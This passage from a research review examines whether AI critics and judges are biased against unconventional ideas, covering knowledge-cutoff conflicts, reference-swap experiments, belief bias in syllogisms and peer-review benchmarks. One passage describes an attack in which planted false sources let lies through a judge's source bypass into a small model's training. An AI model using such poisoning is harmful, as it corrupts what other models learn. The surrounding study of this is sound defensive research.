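Both critics reject 40% of the sound unconventional manuscripts but only 20% of the sound conventional ones, so both have a conservatism bias. Critic A can tell sound from flawed work about equally well in both groups but applies a stricter threshold to unconventional ideas, so lowering that threshold would help. Critic B has trouble telling whether an unconventional idea is sound, so lowering its threshold would also let through more flawed ones. Detecting this difference requires testing the critics on flawed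 manuscripts as well as sound ones.

Detecting a bias against unconventional work would require a large sample. If the true rates of false rejection were 20% for conventional manuscripts and 30% for unconventional ones, a study would need roughly 290 sound manuscripts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing each unconventional manuscript with a similar conventional one could reduce that number. The study would also need flawed manuscripts, which this estimate doesn't include.

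The critic should review each manuscript more than once, each time in a new conversation and without the author's name. It should assess separately whether the evidence supports the conclusion and how likely the conclusion is to be true, so that researchers can tell a low prior from an invented flaw. Human experts should judge the same manuscripts without knowing which results are correct, so that researchers can compare their bias with the critic's. The test should also cover fields other than machine learning, because fields may differ in how much their reviewers and literature favor surprising results. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), for example, uses papers from finance and accounting.

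## Whether models reject true information that is newer than their training data

An idea can look unconventional to an AI critic only because the critic's training data is out of date. A model with a 2025 knowledge cutoff learned from textbooks that give the gluon amplitude as zero, so a proposal that builds on the nonzero result of February 2026 would seem to start from a mistake. If the critic rejects the proposal, the cause may be a missing fact rather than a bias against new ideas.

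Some new information only fills a gap, such as the birthplace of a person who never appeared in the training data. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when new information contradicts what the model learned. The gluon result creates such a conflict, as does any idea that challenges a field's accepted view.

### Fact-checking after the cutoff

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to label claims as true, false or "Unknown". Most of the claims came from fact-checking websites. The study compared how well the models did on claims from before 2024 and on claims from 2025 onwards, after their knowledge cutoffs.

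GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70% on the older claims to 49% on the newer ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to −0.02, so it did no better than guessing. Its share of "Unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. The F1 score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models in the test, fell less, from 73% to 64%.

This is better evidence that the models lacked the information than that they rejected it. "Unknown" is a sensible answer to a question about events after the training cutoff. The scores also count false rumours that a model labelled as true, and they don't show how often a model called true news false.

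With web search, GPT-4o's overall F1 score rose from 64.5% to 83.8%, and that of Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, from 63.5% to 87.0%. These gains are larger than they would be in ordinary use because, to save money, Yang and colleagues ran the search only on claims that the model had already misjudged, so it had no chance to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. GPT-4o still corrected only 53% of its errors. Newer models may search better, but access to the web evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will find the relevant page and change its verdict.

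### When the judge disagrees with the answer key

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that gives the model the new information directly. It studies a common use of AI judges, in which the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and is supposed to mark the candidate correct or incorrect based only on whether it matches the reference.

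The team replaced the reference answers with false ones. In a random swap, the new reference came from another question with the same type of answer. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong but believable answer, such as that Iceland consists of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The team kept a plausible swap only if none of the judges thought it was true.

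Each question then had two references, original and swapped, and a candidate answer matching each, making four pairings. The judge should accept the answer that matches the reference it is given and reject the other. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded all four pairings for questions from four datasets. Three supplied about 1,000 questions each and the fourth supplied 452.

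The drops were largest on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. These are the results for four of the judges with random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference | Rejected the answer that didn't match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
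| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(Accuracy with the swapped reference should be the average of the last two columns. For the reasoning version of Qwen, that average is 84.5%, so the paper's figures don't quite agree.)

When given the swapped reference, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, so its accuracy of near 50% did not come from guessing. It rejected the original answer in 85.5% of cases. It must have used the reference, because a judge that ignored it would have accepted the original answer every time. But GPT-4o also seems to have required answers to agree with what it had learned in training, and once the reference had changed, no answer could match both.

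The reasoning version of Qwen, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, made a different mistake. It almost always accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference, but also accepted the original answer about a quarter of the time. This judge would rarely reject a new finding, but it might still accept the outdated one. GPT-5 made few errors of either kind.

Telling a judge to reason affects it differently from using a model with reasoning built in. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the gap between its accuracy with original and swapped references grew from 48.7 points to 66.2 on the science questions with random swaps. They read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge over the reference. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to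 34.1 points, and worked examples left it at 49.2. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps, where the gap fell from 22.0 points to 17.8, and to 11.8 with a majority vote over several attempts.

Several checks point to knowledge conflict as the cause. The gap almost vanished when the swapped reference matched the judge's own mistaken answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference didn't conflict with their training. The gap was wider when the new reference named a famous person, about whom a model has learned more, and narrower for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. A judge may therefore accept a new office-holder without much trouble, but it may have more difficulty with an unconventional scientific idea, which often contradicts something that textbooks have repeated for decades.

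However, every swapped reference was false. GPT-4o was factually correct to reject Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, even though its task was to follow the reference. The experiment therefore measures whether a model follows a reference, not whether it rejects true new information. It is still relevant because a model can't tell from its training alone whether a surprising reference is a planted error or a discovery made after its cutoff. Plausible swaps are more like real discoveries, and with these GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

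### Whether stronger models are more resistant

GPT-5's results suggest that newer models have largely overcome the problem, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that more advanced training may amplify it.

The researchers first asked each of six models a set of questions in several wordings and kept the questions that the model answered consistently. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

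When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned, so it still relied partly on memory. But when told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

The fall to 33.7%, which Sun and colleagues cite as a reason to expect more bias in stronger judges, shows GPT-5.2 following a passage that it should have ignored. A critic with this weakness would be too quick to accept a believable report of a new discovery, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's fault in the answer-key experiment.

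Also, GPT-5.2 only answered multiple-choice questions in this study and didn't judge anything. The study tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 examples. Its agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one example, the reference answer was only that people can treat a toothache at home. The candidate answer matched this but also repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was an error under the rules, though most people would want a critic to reject such advice.

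The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement between the two papers. GPT-5 only had to compare two short answers, which it could do without considering which was true. GPT-5.2 had to produce an answer, so what it had learned could interfere more. Reviewing a paper is more like the second task because a reviewer has no answer key, so GPT-5's good results may not carry over to reviewing.

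Sun and colleagues also found that explanations make models more likely to follow a passage. When Qwen2.5-14B was told to use only a passage that plausibly contradicted its memory, it answered 70.2% of questions correctly, and 85.5% when the passage also explained why its answer was right. Authors whose results contradict the textbooks might therefore benefit from explaining why the textbook argument fails, as the gluon paper did. But when the same model was meant to answer from memory, the explanations cut its accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1%. GPT-4o had written these explanations for whichever answer the experiment required, and repeating the passage worked about as well as adding an explanation. A model's willingness to follow an explanation is thus weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

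### What a source changes

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, had judges decide which claims a small language model should learn, and tested whether the judges accepted new facts with and without a source. Some claims concerned the birthplaces, jobs and hobbies of invented people, so no judge could know whether they were true. Others contradicted well-known facts. The judges were told that any source provided was correct, and were instructed to act as strict fact-checkers and answer only "True" or "False".

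The judges were two small models, phi4 from Microsoft and Llama 3.2 from Meta. They accepted the following shares of claims.

| Type of claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True update that contradicts a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |
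| True update that contradicts a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| False, contradicts a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When a claim only filled a gap in the model's knowledge, the model was far more likely to accept it if it came with a source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, behaved similarly. It rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims in each run, and these were almost exactly the ones without a source.

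It was reasonable for the judges not to accept an unsourced claim about a stranger, since nothing in the claim shows whether it is true. But the prompt only let them refuse by calling the claim false, which was not reasonable. The 0% acceptance rates therefore reflect both sensible caution and an error that the experiment forced on the judges.

Phi4 rejected 70% of the updates and Llama 60%, even with a source that the prompt described as correct. These rejections are more troubling, but the updates were false variants of real facts that Metales and Grabenheinrich declared true for the experiment. As with the swapped references, the judges disobeyed the instructions by rejecting claims that were actually false.

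The study also tested whether a model's own probabilities can separate true updates from lies. The team measured how much less likely a claim was than the answer the model would have given itself:

g = s(claim) − s(model's own answer)

Here s is the average negative log probability per token, the quantity that perplexity exponentiates. The team set aside claims with g of at least 6, which means that the claim's tokens were, on average, about 400 times less probable than those of the model's own answer (e⁶ ≈ 403). This rule set aside 77% of the lies about known facts and 75% of the true updates. A randomly chosen lie would have a higher g than a randomly chosen update only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. So the improbability of a claim that contradicts accepted knowledge is almost no help in judging whether it is true.

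Metales and Grabenheinrich then let a claim bypass the judge if a trusted source stated the same thing. Sources were available for half the claims. The share of true updates that the small model learned rose from 19% to 47% with phi4 as the judge, and from 23% to 46% with Llama. But false sources can let lies through the bypass. In a further test with a simulated judge, an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, and the share of all lies about known facts that the model learned rose from 8% to 29%.

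### How copies of one report can pass for confirmation

A critic with web search may find several pages that report the same discovery but are all based on one press release. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

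Copies of a report should add very little to a judge's confidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an outlet is four times as likely to print it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the odds that the claim is true from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. Reports from three outlets that each checked the claim independently would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of them just reprinted the other's story, the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

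The team showed four judges 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims each judge accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
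| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Both small judges accepted far more false claims when given three identical reports instead of one, and a note that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. For the two Gemini models, the increase could be chance, although Flash had little room to increase because it already accepted almost everything after a single report. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they weren't detecting which claims were false.

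Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. It accepted 64% of claims with a single report, and would have accepted about as many here if it had counted the three copies as one source. It accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims that carried the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. An accurate note about a story's source could therefore make an AI critic reject genuine news.

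The two studies' prompts also differed in whether they guaranteed that the source was correct. With that guarantee, phi4 accepted 99% of true new facts from a single source, but without it, phi4 accepted a single report only 21% of the time. Much of a judge's apparent openness to new information may therefore depend on what the prompt says about the evidence.

Reports had less influence on claims that contradicted known facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 6% of the updates without any report, 39% with three copies of a report and 53% with three differently worded reports. It accepted lies about known facts at almost the same rates (6%, 31% and 51%). Adding reports made the model accept more claims of both kinds, but did not make it better at distinguishing the updates from the lies.

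In another version of the test, the judges could also answer "Unsure". Given one report about an invented person, phi4 answered "True" for 33% of the false claims, "Unsure" for 68% and "False" for none (the figures are rounded). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "True" for 11%, "Unsure" for 89% and "False" for none. With only two options, phi4 had refused to accept 79% of the same claims. Most of these apparent rejections were therefore uncertainty that phi4 had no way to express. Even with the extra option, phi4 still treated copies as additional evidence, and three identical reports moved it from "Unsure" to "True" in most cases.

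### From new facts to new ideas

The answer to a factual question, such as where someone was born, can be checked against a record. A research idea usually can't be checked this way at the time of review, and it can be sound even if its conclusion later proves wrong. None of these experiments had a judge assess an original argument, so their rejection rates can't be used to estimate how often AI critics falsely reject unconventional ideas.

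They are more informative about an idea's premises. Suppose a proposal depends on three recent findings, and the critic accepts each one independently with the same probability. A critic that accepts sourced facts 65% of the time, as Llama 3.2 did, will accept all three only 27% of the time. At phi4's rate of 99%, that rises to 97%. A weak critic could therefore reject an ordinary proposal merely because it relies on recent findings. Supplying the text of the recent papers should reduce this problem if they fill gaps in what the critic learned and don't contradict it. The physicists' follow-up work on gravitons had this advantage, since the model's prompt contained text from the gluon paper.

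No earlier publication confirms an original idea, so supplying sources isn't enough for a critic to judge one. A critic that accepts only what a source confirms will reject every original contribution, whether or not it challenges the field. The author has to supply other evidence, such as a proof, data or a working program, and the critic has to check it. For example, a critic with the gluon paper in its prompt can look up whether the amplitude is nonzero. But if a student claims that the same reasoning works for another particle, no source can confirm this, and the critic has to follow the student's argument.

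## Whether models confuse an unbelievable conclusion with a bad argument

To follow an argument, an AI critic has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, however strange the conclusion looks. Two syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) show how logic and believability can come apart:

- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.
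- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines.

The first argument is valid because, as long as canines exist, anyone who accepts both premises must accept the absurd conclusion. The second is invalid even though its conclusion is true, because two groups can both exclude cats without sharing any members.

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion rather than by its logic. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) report a similar tendency in language models when they reason about duties or about what is certain or possible. AI researchers usually call this tendency in models a content effect.

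An AI critic with this bias could report a gap in a sound argument for an unconventional claim and miss a real gap in an argument for an accepted one. Syllogisms isolate this bias better than tests of knowledge conflict do, because the model only has to decide whether one statement follows from two others, without accepting any new fact.

### How ten models judged valid and invalid arguments

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the bias in ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. They built 1,280 syllogisms, half with true (plausible) conclusions and half with false (implausible) ones, and tested the models on 30% of them. The two syllogisms above are among their examples. The models answered "valid" or "invalid", either directly or after reasoning step by step.

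The table gives the accuracy of two of the models. The content effect in the last row is the average of two gaps: how much more accurate the model was on valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, and how much more accurate it was on invalid arguments when it was implausible.

| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, step by step |
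|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 92.2% | 99.0% |
| Content effect (points) | 34.8 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and none of those with plausible ones. It also accepted almost a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. All ten models showed some content effect when they answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest, at 41.8 points.

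Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in most models, and with it, no model's effect exceeded 14.7 points. Qwen3-32B was an exception. Reasoning made it more accurate on every type of argument except valid ones with implausible conclusions, which are the closest equivalent to sound unconventional ideas. Based on the percentages, it still rejected 11 of 87 such arguments, compared with 1 of 75 valid arguments with plausible conclusions.

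### Why "valid" and "true" are close together inside a model

Bertolazzi and her colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The team averaged these lists at the point just before a model answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted:

validity direction = average before "valid" − average before "invalid"

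They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way, from cases where the model had to judge whether a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", was true or false. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the two models they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. It was much lower, between −0.17 and 0.13, when they compared the validity direction with the directions for two unrelated judgments, whether a request was harmful and which of two categories contained the other.

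To test whether the overlap affects the models' answers, the team either added the plausibility direction to a layer or subtracted it while the model was judging validity, choosing whichever opposed the model's original verdict. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts for at least one layer. Applying the validity direction also changed the models' judgments of truth.

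This is good evidence that the two judgments share some internal processing. But the team took the directions from the moment before the model answered, and the useful layers were late ones. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so both directions may partly represent a favourable answer.

The overlap doesn't fully explain the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect rose by about 5.6 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so a model can represent the two ideas similarly and still answer correctly.

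The team then tried to remove the bias by adding the difference between a model's average state when judging validity and its average state when judging plausibility. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 points to 4.3, and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The paper gives the same 96.7% for that model's step-by-step reasoning, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The team picked the layer that gave the best results, which may make the intervention look more reliable than it is.

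Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. They didn't test this explanation. If they are right, a model could develop belief bias even if nothing in its training data was hostile to new ideas.

### The SemEval contest and its scoring formula

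SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, set a task in 2026 to reduce belief bias. The organisers released 960 syllogisms for training, balanced almost equally among the four types in the table above, and ranked English-language entries on a separate test set of 191. The ranking used this formula, with accuracy and content effect on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

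A system with an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 0 scores 95. At the same accuracy, a content effect of 1 lowers the score to about 56. If the content effect is 5, the denominator is 1 + ln(6), or about 2.79, and the score is about 34.

The contest's content effect measures more than belief bias, though. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the accuracy gap between valid and invalid ones. Suppose a system rejects every invalid argument and accepts 90% of the valid ones, whether or not the conclusion is believable. It has no belief bias, but its accuracy is 10 points lower on valid arguments than on invalid ones, so its content effect is 5 and it scores 34.

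*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system with a similar result. A language model translated each syllogism into formal logic, and a program called Z3 checked whether the conclusion followed. The system correctly judged about 98% of the invalid arguments but only about half of the valid ones. Its content effect was 26.3, even though believability made little difference and the system did slightly better on valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable.

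Chance also affects the scores. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would have an average content effect of about 2.3 on the test set, because a few random errors rarely fall evenly across four groups of about 48 arguments. That effect alone would cut the system's score to less than half of a perfect score. When they compared simulated unbiased systems with the real entries, only four entries had a content effect too large to attribute to chance.

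The best systems avoided the bias by not using the language model to judge whether an argument was valid. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each syllogism in a standard form with letters in place of the subject matter, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." An ordinary program then looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible. The system scored 100, with perfect accuracy and no content effect. The system in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also scored 100 by extracting the form and looking it up.

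Small models did much worse on their own. Kartáč and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 500 of the training syllogisms. When it judged validity itself, its accuracy was 84.2% and its content effect was 14.7. When it only translated the arguments for a theorem prover, its accuracy rose to 95.8% and its content effect fell to 2.3. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models that learned from a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language and had no separate checker. The best scored 27.8.

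### Whether reasoning models still show the bias

Gemini 3 Flash needed little help. When Muhamad and colleagues had it judge the English syllogisms by itself, its accuracy was 98.4% and its content effect was 2.1, about what an unbiased system with that accuracy would get by chance.

They nevertheless attribute some of Gemini's errors to plausibility bias. In their main example, the premises are that no bikes are cars and that all bikes are vehicles, and the conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. The answer key marks this argument invalid, but Gemini judged it valid. If bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and the contest generally assumed that the things named in an argument exist. Kartáč and colleagues classify an argument of the same form, about birds, fish and animals, as logically valid but not a proper syllogism, because "birds" appears in all three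 statements. So Gemini's answer may have been logically correct, even though the argument broke a rule about form.

Other models trained to reason vary widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on arguments where logic agreed with intuition and arguments where it didn't. Twelve did worse when the two conflicted, and the average gap was 10.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% when they agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.2% and 98.4%. But Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, also trained to reason, fell 28 points, from 86.3% to 58.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, had a drop nearly as large, at 31.6 points.

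Models can also justify a biased answer in their written reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had to reason step by step about an invalid argument for the true conclusion that no birds are cows. The model called this argument a classic example of a valid deductive argument. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that adding reasoning to the worked examples in a prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.8 to 10.1, though they tested only 200 syllogisms.

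The best models' near-perfect results don't establish that they would be unbiased reviewers. A syllogism has three short sentences, and a model that can check it completely has little need to rely on whether the conclusion sounds right. A research paper may contain dozens of steps, some of them unstated. If belief bias appears mainly when a model can't check the logic, a model could show none on syllogisms and still be substantially biased when reviewing papers, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

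### Why an implausible conclusion is evidence in science

Research criticism also differs from a logic test because the premises are in doubt. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the absurd conclusion of the first syllogism is a good reason to doubt its premises (in this case, "All canines are cats"), though not its logic. The premises of a research paper include its measurements, its code and assumptions that its authors may not have noticed. A reader who finds the conclusion hard to believe therefore has some evidence of an error, even before finding one.

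A simple model shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose one study in ten has a hidden error. A study without an error reports a certain claim only if the claim is true, while a study with an error reports it half the time, whether or not it is true. Let p be the probability that the claim was true before anyone did the study. If a study reports the claim, then

probability of a hidden error = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × p)

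The probability is about 6% for an expected result with p = 0.9 and about 74% for a surprising result with p = 0.02, even if both teams worked with equal care. It is therefore rational to examine the study with the surprising result much more closely.

The critic should then update this estimate after examining the work. Suppose it checks the surprising study with a method that catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden error falls from 74% to about 36%. For a formal proof, a check might catch 99% of errors, and finding none would lower the probability to about 3%.

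After the first check, the critic could accurately say there is about a one-in-three chance of an error it hasn't found, but it couldn't accurately say there is a specific flaw. A model that calls a valid syllogism invalid because the conclusion is absurd confuses these two claims. It reports a fault in the logic when its only evidence is that the conclusion is false.

Even accurate criticism can put unconventional papers at a disadvantage if the critic examines them more closely. Suppose 100 conventional papers and 100 unconventional ones each include 20 with serious errors. A critic that flags 50% of the flawed conventional papers and 80% of the flawed unconventional ones will correctly report 10 and 16 papers. It hasn't rejected any sound paper, but it makes unconventional work look worse than conventional work of the same quality. The models that accepted invalid arguments with believable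 conclusions similarly missed errors in arguments whose conclusions seemed plausible.

Misreading can also lead a critic to report a flaw that isn't there. In their main system, Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each syllogism, and used Z3 to settle votes of three to two. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was wrong in 11 of those cases, each time rejecting a valid argument because the language model had mistranslated it. One argument was that some fish are penguins and all penguins belong to the class of birds, so some birds are fish. The model apparently treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different things, which broke the link between the premises and the conclusion. Eight of the 11 arguments had unbelievable content, though with so few cases this could be chance.

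The same thing could happen with a paper that departs from its field's usual assumptions. If a critic read the textbook assumption into the gluon paper, it would be checking a different argument from the one the physicists made, and it could report that argument's failure as a flaw in the paper.

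## Prompts and tests that separate soundness from plausibility

If a review form asks for only one score, that score combines a critic's doubts about the conclusion with objections to the argument. An obvious remedy is to ask for several scores. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu tested whether separate scores carry different information.

The study used 276 finance papers from 2024 conferences. GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, scored each paper from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (how clear the writing is), and from 0 to 100 overall. It scored every paper four times, each in a new session, and the researchers averaged the results. Within two years, 18 of the papers (6.5%) had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals.

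The overall scores averaged 81.9 with a standard deviation of only 2.4, but the small differences predicted publication. A paper scoring one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of the journals, a rise of 2.9 percentage points on the 6.5% base rate. This estimate adjusts for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. Memorized publication outcomes don't seem to explain the link either. When the team gave GPT-4o the titles and authors and asked whether the papers had appeared in a journal, it answered "I don't know" for 90% of them.

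The four separate scores did not contribute equally. The table shows the factor by which the odds of publication multiply when a score rises by one standard deviation, calculated from the study's coefficients, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.9) | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.5) |
| Exposition | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.2) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Originality | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) |
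| Significance | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.4) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.6) |

Lu, Luo and Yu conclude that language models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. Their sample of 18 published papers is small for such a strong conclusion. The intervals are wide enough that GPT-5's significance score could be as informative as its correctness score. The same pattern appeared in 41 accounting papers, but only five of those reached a leading journal.

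The team also tried adding a well-known guide for referees to the start of the prompt. The guide says that most submitted papers are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. Adding it evidently didn't help GPT-4o recognise importance. The model's originality and significance scores still didn't predict publication, and its overall score stopped predicting it.

But editors may themselves be conservative. If they undervalue original work, a model that recognised such work would get no credit in this test. Lu, Luo and Yu cite evidence that journals once rejected papers that later became classics. The two-year limit could make this worse, because journals accept some surprising papers unusually slowly. The results for originality could reflect a failing of GPT-4o, of the editors or of both.

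The near-zero correlation (0.05) between GPT-4o's correctness and originality scores bears more directly on conservatism bias. If GPT-4o had tended to fault the reasoning of papers it considered original, the correlation would have been negative. This is only mild evidence that it was fair, since a paper can be original without contradicting anything, and the conferences had already filtered out many papers.

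Some journals already limit AI to the judgments it seems to make best. *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, runs conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems but does not assess the papers' contribution.

### Making the critic point to the error

An author can't tell from a low correctness score what is wrong. If the critic has to quote the faulty passage, the author can check the objection, which is hard to do with a general remark that the claim seems doubtful.

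In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can find errors that undermine a paper's claims. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter machine-learning papers to invalidate one of their main claims. They discarded any error that the same model could find again when it searched the altered paper, which left 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspect passages for each, most serious first. A model succeeded if any of its passages matched the planted error.

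GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when all ten of its passages counted. The other models found 19.8% to 35.2%. When only the top passage counted, GPT-5 found 9.0% and the others found 5% to 9%.

These errors were unusually hard to find because the filtering removed the easy ones. Only about 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed every filter. GPT-5 had missed all of these during the filtering, but it later found 31% of them. Running a critic more than once may therefore help, although the scoring was more lenient the second time.

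With detection rates like these, a critic's failure to find an error is weak evidence that an idea is sound. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of being sound, and the critic catches 39% of flawed ideas and never objects to a sound one. If the critic reports no error, the chance that the idea is sound rises only to 3.2%.

*FLAWS* also doesn't measure how often the models flagged sound passages. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages per paper, most of which did not contain the planted error. Some of these may have had weaknesses from the original paper, and others may have had nothing wrong with them. This matters for unconventional ideas because a prompt that demands an error may lead the critic to invent one. Still, asking for errors does seem to help when they exist. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 13 papers in which GPT-4 was better at finding flaws when asked specifically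 for errors than when asked to review the paper.

### Counting objections to sound work

To find out how often critics invent flaws, researchers need to give them papers without planted errors and judge every objection. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. They also planted a total of 357 errors in copies of the preprints, so they could measure both missed errors and false objections for the same critics.

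They tested 12 reviewing systems. Some were single models given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others were the same models given a 978-line structured prompt. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with programs that check mathematics, numbers and citations. The table gives some of the results.

| Reviewer | Field | Planted errors found | Objections to clean copies judged false |
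|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, structured prompt | Astrophysics | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured prompt | Astrophysics | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | Machine learning | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, structured prompt | Machine learning | 81.1% | 13.0% |
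| Skepthical | Machine learning | 76.7% | 4.0% |

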